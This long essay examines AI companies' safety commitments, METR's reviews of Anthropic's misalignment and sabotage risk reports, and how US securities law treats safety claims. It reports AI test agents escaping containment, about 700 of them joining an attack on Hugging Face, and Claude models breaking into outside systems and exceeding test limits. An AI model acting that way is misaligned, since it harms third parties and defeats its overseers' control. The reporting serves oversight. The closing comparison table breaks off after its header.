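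Another part of the policy did constrain the company. Anthropic had promised to apply stronger safeguards to any model it couldn't show was clearly below a danger threshold. In May 2025 it couldn't show this for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards, including filters to block help with biological weapons. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, and that Anthropic disclosed this only in August. During those eleven months, people who assumed the filters covered every use of the company's models had no way of finding out that they were wrong.

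### Promises to publish

Checking whether a company has published a document is much easier. In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on all significant new models, including safety evaluation results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Google described the early version as experimental, but the commitment had no exception for experimental releases, and people were already using the model. That November, Google published a report under its safety framework when it released Gemini 3 Pro.

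At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, promised that before a summit in Paris the following February they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Meta published its framework a week early. xAI posted a draft on the day the summit opened, but the draft applied only to future models. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months but took six, and in the meantime it released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card.

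*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scores all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and checked each company's public record against them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did particularly badly on securing model weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy a trained model. The average score for that commitment was 17%, and 11 companies got zero.

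The study is best read as a measure of how much evidence of compliance the companies had given the public, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. A company can protect its model weights well while saying little about how, and secrecy may even help. Several of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than the best ones available in 2023, and some of the companies weren't trying to build such models.

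The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is broader and relies more on judgment. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, Axios reports. They used mostly public documents, plus a survey that five companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. All nine companies were weakest on existential safety, which includes keeping control of very capable systems.

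The institute is a campaign group, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". These views matter less for findings that anyone can check by comparing two versions of a policy, such as whether a company removed a promise to pause. But a panel with different views might well have graded a company's plans for controlling superintelligence differently. The three companies that failed also didn't answer the survey, so their grades may partly reflect how little they disclose. Mistral objected that the approach penalizes companies that release their models openly.

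### A correct conclusion with weak support

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that misalignment in its models will contribute to a catastrophe. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating was still "very low" in February 2026. In August, Anthropic raised it to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

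Anthropic supported the August rating with eight claims. The first was that its models were unlikely to have the strong covert capabilities needed to do serious damage unnoticed. Most of the others were about alignment and safeguards. For example, Anthropic argued that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment that affected a model's behavior everywhere, and that its defenses would probably prevent several less extreme kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

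METR reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

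If Anthropic would have rated the risk as low even when it was higher, its rating is weak evidence, however accurate it turns out to be. METR's agreement adds some evidence because METR relied on its own view of what the models can do. That basis becomes weaker as the models improve. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and a misaligned model would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe because it isn't very capable. The overall risk is 0.02%. If the next model is just as likely to be misaligned but would have a 1-in-20 chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 1%, or fifty times as high. Someone who remembered only that METR had agreed with Anthropic would not expect this increase.

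The October review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

METR had already judged Anthropic's conclusions separately from its evidence twice that year. In March it agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR (2026) said the main disagreement was over how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect a problem. In the full review, METR (2026) called several of the supporting claims weak and gave some weight to the fact that people had used the model for weeks without major incidents.

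In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR criticized the survey's small sample and how Anthropic framed its questions, and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

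The next review of that topic, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered models that Anthropic had by July 15. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had set that threshold at twice the pace that AI progress had before AI began to speed it up.

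Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company conceded in the private version of its report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that calling it roughly two would have told readers more. Anthropic did say publicly that it had become less confident in its assessment, but a reader of the public version would still have thought the company was further from its threshold than its own staff believed.

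METR may have its own biases. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account because it is too close to the company, too thinly staffed and too dependent on the company's permission. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties would presumably make it more lenient, so they are a better reason to doubt its agreement that the risk was low than its criticism of the evidence.

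Anthropic has since given METR better access, as Amodei promised in September 2026. On October 15, it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It also gave them company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic can redact confidential information from METR's risk analyses but can't veto their publication. The promise was specific, and Anthropic began to carry it out within about a month.

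### Testing and containment in 2026

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed containment and robust oversight among safeguards against misaligned models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had never said that all its test environments used every listed safeguard, so the attack didn't prove the framework false. But anyone who had read the list as a description of how OpenAI ran its tests would have been badly misled.

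OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, the same month it happened. Anthropic took much longer to discover some of its own incidents. On July 30 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some relevant transcripts. The company found these in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

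Anthropic published its account of the January incident on September 9, about eight months after it happened but less than six weeks after finding it. Most of the delay therefore came before the company detected it. A stricter duty to report known incidents would have saved a few weeks at most, whereas a better search in January could have saved months. The prospect of showing its records to an outsider helped the company find the incident it had missed.

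In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew about this when Anthropic rated the model's risk of sabotage as very low in February and METR reviewed that risk in March. The break-in happened during testing, so METR was right that there had been no major incidents in the weeks of public use, and both organizations might have given the same ratings if they had known about it.

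On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had gone beyond the limits set for it in the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model did so in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access. In this case and the four that Anthropic found, the models' alignment training wasn't enough to keep them within bounds. The incidents don't show how often the public versions would do the same, because the tested models ran, as is normal in such tests, without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models.

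Anthropic also gave conflicting explanations. In a letter to Congress, it said that the best explanation for incidents in which Claude hacked outside organizations was a misconfigured test environment, not "misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on August 31, attributed the incidents to poor operational security but also to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's earlier system cards, which it noted had described both problems, turned out to be a better guide to the incidents than the letter.

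### What the record leaves out

People remember broken promises better than kept ones, so a list of well-known claims will make companies look less reliable than they are. OpenAI's Superalignment announcement is famous for pledging 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, but it also said OpenAI planned to share its research results broadly. Few critics mention that in December 2023 the team published a substantial paper on how weaker models could supervise stronger ones, and that OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers.

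Companies select from the record too. Calvin's list has nine items from about a year of Anthropic's conduct, including the letter to Congress and the weaker scaling policy. Amodei replied with a list of things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, such as supporting California's AI safety law SB 53 and building strict biological safeguards. Both lists can be accurate, but neither shows how often the company does what it says. To find that out, someone would have to collect every promise a company made over a given period before checking what became of them.

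Many of those promises would be impossible to score. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). By its own account, it was training a much more powerful model the following month. Both statements could be true, since a company can train a powerful model more slowly than it otherwise would. Anthropic's risk ratings are hard to score, like any forecast of an unlikely event, because a year without a catastrophe doesn't show that the risk was low.

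Standards also change before anyone can apply them. In its August report, Anthropic listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone scoring the company has to choose between the threshold in force when it made a claim and the later one. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but a scorer who always uses the latest version will rarely find a broken promise.

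Some of the most important deadlines have not arrived. OpenAI's four-year deadline falls in July 2027, and Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could become capable of taking over the internet by that September. Judging companies only by the deadlines they miss would favor those that promise the least, because a company that never gives a number or a date has no deadline to miss.

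## How US securities law treats claims about safety

US securities law lets investors sue over some false statements, including statements about safety. It protects only people who buy or sell shares and other securities, so a customer or legislator who believed the same statement has no claim under it. Even investors usually lose if the statement was vague or the executive sincerely believed it.

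Judges decide many of these cases before anyone has presented evidence. When a company asks the court to dismiss a suit, the judge assumes the investors' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. A statement the judge calls actionable at this stage could support a claim, but no one has yet proved it false.

### Two rules for false statements

The broader rule is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It prohibits misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule can cover a statement in a filing, an essay or a podcast, as long as investors could be expected to rely on it.

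Rule 10b-5 also covers private companies such as OpenAI. In 2018 the SEC used it against Theranos, a blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million without listing its shares. But someone who buys shares privately must show that they relied on the false statement itself. If shares trade on an efficient market, courts presume that a public falsehood affected the price and that buyers relied on the price.

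An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must also show scienter, a guilty state of mind. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, defined scienter as fraudulent intent or "deliberate recklessness", an extreme departure from ordinary care. The investor has to allege facts that make scienter at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. Internal messages would often be the best evidence, but investors generally can't demand them until their suit survives a motion to dismiss.

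Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is narrower and much stricter. It applies only to the registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) explains that buyers can sue over an untrue statement of material fact in this document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. If a company writes in its registration statement that a filter blocks 99% of attacks when it blocks 90%, the company can be liable even if everyone who worked on the document believed the higher figure. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company can't.

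If the chief executive gave the same wrong figure in an interview, Section 11 wouldn't apply. Investors would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and show that the executive knew the figure was wrong or was reckless in giving it.

### Puffery

Under either rule, courts dismiss claims based on puffery, meaning praise or optimism too vague to be true or false, because they assume a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on it. Polek (2026), in *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud*, gives the example of Align Technology, a maker of clear dental braces, which called China a "great growth market" and its performance there "tremendous". In 2022 the Ninth Circuit treated both remarks as ordinary corporate optimism.

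Polek, an economic consultant, questions whether investors ignore optimistic talk about AI, as courts assume. She cites a study showing that companies' share prices rose after their first substantive AI disclosures in annual reports. But those disclosures had some substance, so the finding fits the courts' assumption fairly well. Hutton, Miller and Skinner's earlier finding also fits, because investors learned from forecasts of good earnings only when managers added something verifiable. The assumption is less safe for legislators and customers, who hear the same reassurances and may have less practice at discounting them.

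Investors filed about 16 AI-related class actions in 2025, or 8% of all federal securities class actions, and many of them accused companies of exaggerating what their AI could do. Two rulings from that year show what courts look for. In one, GigaCloud, an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, had said it used AI to run its logistics. *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions* (Jacobsen and Liu, 2026) reports that investors found nine former employees who had worked on the logistics systems and could describe the manual calculations involved. The court dismissed the complaints about "vague corporate-speak" but let the one about AI in logistics proceed.

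The software company GitLab fared better, although it had told investors that it already had 14 AI features. Three former employees alleged that its AI performed poorly, but *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) reports that they didn't identify a single feature that underperformed. The court dismissed the case. A specific claim therefore gives investors something to disprove, but they still need help from someone with inside knowledge. The same will often be true of claims about AI safety, since few outsiders can inspect the systems.

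### Opinions

The GitLab court also gave weight to the company's habit of saying "we believe", "we think" and "we feel". These words matter because of the Omnicare ruling.

Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing home residents, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued over the statement of belief.

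The Supreme Court held that an opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It gave the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, not knowing that a competitor released one with higher resolution a month earlier. Her statement is false even though she made an innocent mistake. If she instead says she believes they have the highest resolution, her statement is true, because she does believe it.

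An opinion can still lead to liability if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if it misleads investors about its basis. An executive would be stating a false fact by saying, "I believe our model is safe because an outside laboratory tested it," when no laboratory did. According to JD Supra's summary of the ruling, Omnicare could have been liable for misleading investors about the basis of its opinion if it had given that opinion against its lawyers' advice without disclosing this.

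By the same reasoning, an executive who says "I believe this model is safe to release" may be implying that the company tested it properly. If it hadn't, or if its safety team had advised against the release, the opinion could be misleading even if the executive believed it. But the Supreme Court added that investors don't expect every fact a company knows to support its opinion. One engineer's concerns probably wouldn't make the opinion misleading, and an executive who read too much into the results of reasonable tests would usually be protected.

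The Omnicare case was about Section 11, but the Ninth Circuit has since used the same test for claims under Rule 10b-5, including those against Tesla.

### Silence and half-truths

Someone who says nothing at all is harder to sue. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned Macquarie, whose subsidiary stored fuel oil with a sulfur content of nearly 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

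An investor argued that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the threat. The justices unanimously held that failing to make a required disclosure isn't enough for a private suit under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. That part prohibits half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out something essential. It doesn't prohibit pure omissions, so investors need to point to a company statement that the omission made misleading.

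An AI company that says nothing about how its model did on a test for deception has made a pure omission. If it publishes 39 good results as its complete safety evaluation but leaves out a fortieth test that the model failed, it has told a half-truth. The ruling therefore gives a company with one bad result a legal reason to publish nothing, in addition to any commercial reasons.

Registration statements are again an exception, because Section 11 lets buyers sue if a company leaves out a material fact that the rules require it to include. The SEC can also enforce its own disclosure rules when private investors can't sue.

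### The safe harbor for forecasts

Congress created the safe harbor in 1995 to protect companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that didn't come true. Under the U.S. Code, a company can qualify by labeling a statement as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the outcome. Even without the label and warnings, it is protected unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. The law also protects immaterial forecasts.

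Suppose the chief executive of a listed AI company says that its next model will have effective safeguards by June. If the company has published specific warnings about what could delay them, the first route protects the forecast. Read literally, that route applies even if the executive knew that June was impossible, though some judges have been reluctant to go that far. If the company gave no such warnings, the second route still protects an executive who believed the forecast. It also protects an executive who was reckless, because recklessness counts as scienter under Rule 10b-5 but isn't actual knowledge.

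An executive who wants to use the first route in conversation must say that the statement is a forecast and that actual results might differ materially, and must tell listeners where to find a document that explains the risks. Few people do this on a podcast, and those who don't must rely on the second route.

The definition of a forward-looking statement covers financial projections, statements about future economic performance, management's plans and objectives (including those for the company's products), and the assumptions behind any of these. A plan to strengthen a safeguard clearly fits. A prediction that AI won't escape human control in the next decade might fall outside the definition unless the company's plans or financial forecasts depend on it. A court could still treat such a prediction as an opinion.

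The safe harbor can save a company a lot of money because judges pause most discovery, the stage at which companies must hand over documents, while they decide whether the safe harbor applies. The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that companies often settle mainly because of the cost of discovery.

Only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC can use the safe harbor. Google's parent company, Alphabet, can therefore use it, but a private company such as OpenAI can't. The law also excludes statements made in connection with an IPO, so Anthropic couldn't use the safe harbor for forecasts in its November prospectus. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* repeats these limits for claims under the Securities Act, such as those based on Section 11. The exclusion makes sense because investors in a newly listed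 company have little record of past forecasts to judge it by.

A company also loses the safe harbor for three years after a court or regulator finds that it violated the antifraud rules, unless the SEC makes an exception. The safe harbor also excludes tender offers, penny stocks and audited financial statements, among other things. It applies only to private suits, so it doesn't protect a company from the SEC.

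Companies that the safe harbor doesn't cover can still use an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". It protects forecasts, including those in an IPO, if the company attached warnings about the specific risk that later materialized. Unlike the safe harbor, it doesn't protect a forecast made without warnings, even if the speaker was honest.

The bespeaks caution doctrine doesn't cover claims about the present either. In a 2010 case about the brokerage firm MF Global's IPO, the federal appeals court in New York held that the doctrine didn't protect the company's descriptions of the risk controls it already had. An AI company that describes its existing safeguards in a prospectus would presumably face the same limit.

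### When warnings mislead

The warnings that protect a company's forecasts can themselves be misleading. SEC rules require companies to describe the material risks to their business in the "Risk Factors" section of their filings. Katten, a law firm, surveys several recent rulings that allowed investors to sue over statements in that section. Such rulings used to be uncommon, because a warning about what might happen looks like a statement about the future.

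In 2021, the exercise bike maker Peloton warned in its filings that it might end up with too much inventory and have to sell it at a discount. Investors alleged that it already had too much and was discounting it. In August 2025, the federal appeals court in New York ruled that the warning could support a claim, because a company misleads readers if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened.

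One of the three judges, Jon Newman, dissented, saying he had a "high degree of confidence" that the suit would eventually fail because shareholders wouldn't prove that Peloton had intended to defraud them (Insurance Journal, 2025). In September 2026, Peloton's law firm, Jenner & Block (2026), announced that the trial judge had dismissed all the remaining claims, though the investors could ask to amend their complaint.

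In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit went further in a case about Funko, a maker of collectible figures. Funko had warned of possible problems with its inventory, warehouse and IT systems, and investors said those problems had already begun. The court held that the safe harbor didn't apply, because warning that something could happen implied that it hadn't happened yet, which was a claim about the present. Investors suing over such a warning can therefore argue that the company was reckless, without having to prove actual knowledge. The New York court hadn't decided this question in Peloton's case.

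In *Growing Exceptions, Shrinking PSLRA Safe Harbor*, Roberts (2026) argues that this reasoning could destroy the safe harbor. He defends companies in such suits, so he has an interest in the answer, but he makes a good point. Nearly every forecast implies that the speaker knows of nothing that would seriously undermine it. If that implication counted as a statement of present fact, hardly any forecast would be protected. Courts could avoid this by limiting the Funko ruling to warnings about problems that have already occurred.

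An AI company could be liable under these rulings if it warned that its models "could" break into other organizations' systems when it knew they already had. If it hadn't noticed the break-ins, investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would have trouble showing scienter. Anthropic took months to find some of its own incidents, and such a warning would have carried little risk of liability during that time. A company that monitors its models less therefore has less knowledge that investors could use against it, though they could still show scienter if it was reckless not to look.

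A warning can also mislead by leaving out the size of a problem. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for vehicles, told investors in its prospectus that its profit margins would probably fall as it sold more of a cheaper type of sensor. In February 2026 a federal trial court in New York agreed that this warning disclosed the direction of the risk and its general cause. But the company hadn't disclosed how much lower the margins on the cheaper sensors already were, and the court let the claim proceed. By analogy, if an AI company's own tests showed that its safeguards missed 40% of attacks, warning that they "may not stop every attack" might not be enough.

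In April, the same court dismissed a suit against the database company MongoDB because its warnings were specific enough. MongoDB had named the product that customers might use less and given reasons. These rulings encourage companies to give detailed and current warnings, but a judge in an earlier case about the software company SolarWinds observed that very specific warnings can help attackers. AI companies could make the same argument, sometimes correctly, about known ways around their safeguards.

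The SEC may change its rules on risk factors. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes a February speech in which Atkins suggested a new safe harbor that would let companies leave out generic risks and concentrate on their own. The stock exchange operator Nasdaq wants the rules to state that risk factors are only about the future, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. That change would undercut the reasoning in the Funko case. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, replied that even when a risk is common to many companies, investors need to know how exposed each one is. This is true of AI safety, where one company's safeguards can be much weaker than another's.

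### Driverless cars

The court cases that come closest to addressing claims about AI safety involve self-driving cars. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued over what the companies had said about the technology and the accident.

In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan dismissed the claims about Cruise's use of "fully driverless" but allowed those about "Level 4 autonomy" to proceed. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, explain that investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, whereas "Level 4" has a technical definition, published by the Society of Automotive Engineers, that the court could measure the claim against. In an article five months earlier, Pao and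 two other colleagues gave a slightly different reason: the court found it too difficult at that stage to judge whether the cars met the definition. On either account, the claim survived because Cruise had used a term with a published definition.

AI safety has few agreed standards of this kind. The nearest equivalents may be the danger thresholds that some companies publish for their own models. If an executive says that a model is below such a threshold, a court can compare that claim with the test results, at least if the company has defined the threshold clearly.

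Cruise also publicly suggested that its car had stopped on impact in the accident, and didn't mention that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. But it had to tell regulators what had happened, and the full story came out after California suspended its permit. The court compared the two accounts and found that they differed enough for investors to allege both falsity and scienter. Regulators' records can therefore give investors inside information they usually lack.

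The investors who sued Tesla and Musk had less success. They challenged statements from 2019 to 2023 about the safety and abilities of Tesla's self-driving technology and when it would become fully autonomous. The trial court dismissed the suit, then called Lamontagne v. Tesla, in September 2024, according to Tesla's lawyers, Quinn Emanuel (2025). It treated the word "superhuman" and the aim of getting "as close to perfection as possible" as puffery. Jacobsen and Liu recount that it viewed claims that safety "bears out in the statistics", and references to "objective numbers" on injuries, as actionable.

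Despite that distinction, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in December 2025, finding that the investors hadn't adequately alleged that any of the statements was false. Tesla had told people that its technology required "a fully attentive driver", so Musk had claimed only that people drive more safely with the technology than without it. The investors' evidence of technical flaws and driver interventions didn't disprove that. Musk had also called the cars "capable of zero intervention drives", but he had mentioned that he still had to intervene. At least four of his eight predictions about timing were clearly opinions, and the investors hadn't shown that he disbelieved them.

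The court also found no strong evidence of scienter. Musk had sold many shares, but he needed money to buy Twitter. Tesla had repeatedly warned investors that its technology was complex and might take longer than planned, and the judges thought these warnings made fraud less likely. AI executives may therefore have another motive to give general warnings about risk, which could later help defend their reassurances in court.

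The ruling isn't binding precedent. Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports that the judges refused in January to reconsider it. *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (Ruscoe, 2026) reports that other investors have since sued Tesla over its self-driving claims, and that the company has asked the court to dismiss that suit too.

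### Boeing and BP

Regulators can successfully pursue statements that sound like puffery and that private investors might struggle to challenge. In November 2018, a month after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, Boeing said the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that Boeing already knew from an internal review that the plane's flight-control software posed an ongoing safety problem. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

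The SEC accused Boeing and its former chief executive of negligence, a much lower standard than scienter, which means intent or recklessness. It used a section of the Securities Act that only the SEC can enforce in civil cases. Private investors challenging the same press release under Rule 10b-5 would have had to prove scienter. Because Boeing settled, no court decided whether the statement was too vague to be actionable.

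After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, investors sued BP over its earlier claims about process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks). They alleged that BP had presented a new safety management system as covering its operations generally, when it didn't apply to contractor-owned rigs such as Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas allowed some of these claims to proceed. As with Cruise, a claim with a definite scope was easier to challenge than a general commitment to safety.

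In 2015 a federal appeals court nevertheless refused to let investors who had bought BP shares before the explosion sue as a group. Some of them might have bought even if they had known the true risk, and the court said it couldn't settle that question for everyone at once. Investors who bought after the explosion, while BP was understating the size of the spill, could sue together, and BP paid $175 million to settle with them. If an AI company's false reassurance came to light only through a disaster, its investors could face the same obstacle, and many would have lost too little to sue alone.

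### Five sentences an executive might say

The table applies these rules to five invented sentences, starting with the vaguest. In the first column of results, the chief executive of a listed AI company says them in an interview without any warnings attached. In the second, a company puts them in the registration statement for its IPO. Courts could disagree about some of the sentences, especially the fourth.

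| Sentence | In an interview | In an IPO registration statement |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Protected as puffery | Protected as puffery |
| "I believe our safeguards are adequate." | Protected if sincere, unless the executive knowingly or recklessly misleads people about its basis | Protected if sincere and based on the kind of testing investors would expect |
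| "We plan to have stronger safeguards by June." | Protected unless the executive knew it was false | No safe harbor, but specific warnings can protect it |
| "Attackers could get past our safeguards." | Exposed if attackers already had and the executive knew or was reckless | Exposed if attackers already had, possibly even if nobody knew |
| "Our filter blocked 99% of attacks in March." | Exposed if false and the executive knew or was reckless | Exposed if false, even through an honest mistake |

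Suppose the filter blocked only 90% of attacks in March, attackers have already beaten the safeguards, and the stronger ones won't be ready until December. An executive who knew this could be sued over any of the last four sentences, but probably not over the first. The first is also the least useful to a listener, since almost any executive would say it.

If the executive doesn't know any of this and sincerely believes all five sentences after reasonable testing, saying them in an interview would probably not lead to liability, even though listeners would be just as misled as if the executive had lied. In the registration statement, the last two could lead to liability, because Section 11 doesn't require scienter.

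Lawyers can tell which statements carry the least legal risk. Pao, Brien and Quinn advise companies to document the basis for each claim before making it, which should make their statements more accurate. They also advise companies to use plain, non-technical language and to check for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into one a court can test. A company could follow that advice by making its claims more careful or just vaguer.

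The finance chiefs whose stock market forecasts were so often wrong would face little risk of liability under Rule 10b-5, because they believed their forecasts. An AI executive who is equally overconfident about a safeguard has much the same protection, provided the company hasn't ignored obvious warning signs. Section 11 is the main exception, but it covers only what a company puts in a registration statement, and executives make most of their safety claims elsewhere.

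## Anthropic's account of AI risk inside and outside its prospectus

Within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, people at Anthropic described the dangers of AI in social media posts, an essay and a prospectus. False statements in the posts and the essay carried little legal risk. The prospectus was subject to liability under Section 11, and its forecasts had no safe harbor. Comparing these texts gives some idea of how a company changes what it says when the penalties for false statements are higher, although the texts also differed in other ways.

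### From a resignation to a share sale

Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares when the public argument began. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He said Anthropic's researchers understood the danger but raced ahead because they trusted nobody else to be careful. He thought a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views of his post within two days.

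Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, agreed with Coxon the same day. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him as writing, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade, which runs to 2036, well past "the end of the decade" that Coxon had written about. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He wrote that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about future systems that emerge from AI improving itself.

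Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers had methods to nudge their models towards better behavior but "nothing that can robustly align them". He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

The company's official response was much calmer. City AM quotes a spokesperson saying that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the newspaper says sets out when to slow development. But since February, that policy had no longer committed Anthropic to slowing down on its own.

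On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Puel (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had called AI an existential risk but thought slowing its development was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on regardless. Now he wanted companies to slow the rate at which their models improve. He wrote that AI's growing role in building its successors had sped up progress since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He thought that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

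Amodei proposed that leading AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares.

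Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on October 26 and sold shares to the public on November 19.

### The same danger in three kinds of text

The table compares what Anthropic's safety staff, Amodei and the company wrote on five points.

| | Safety staff, September | Amodei's essay, September 12 | Prospectus, October 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
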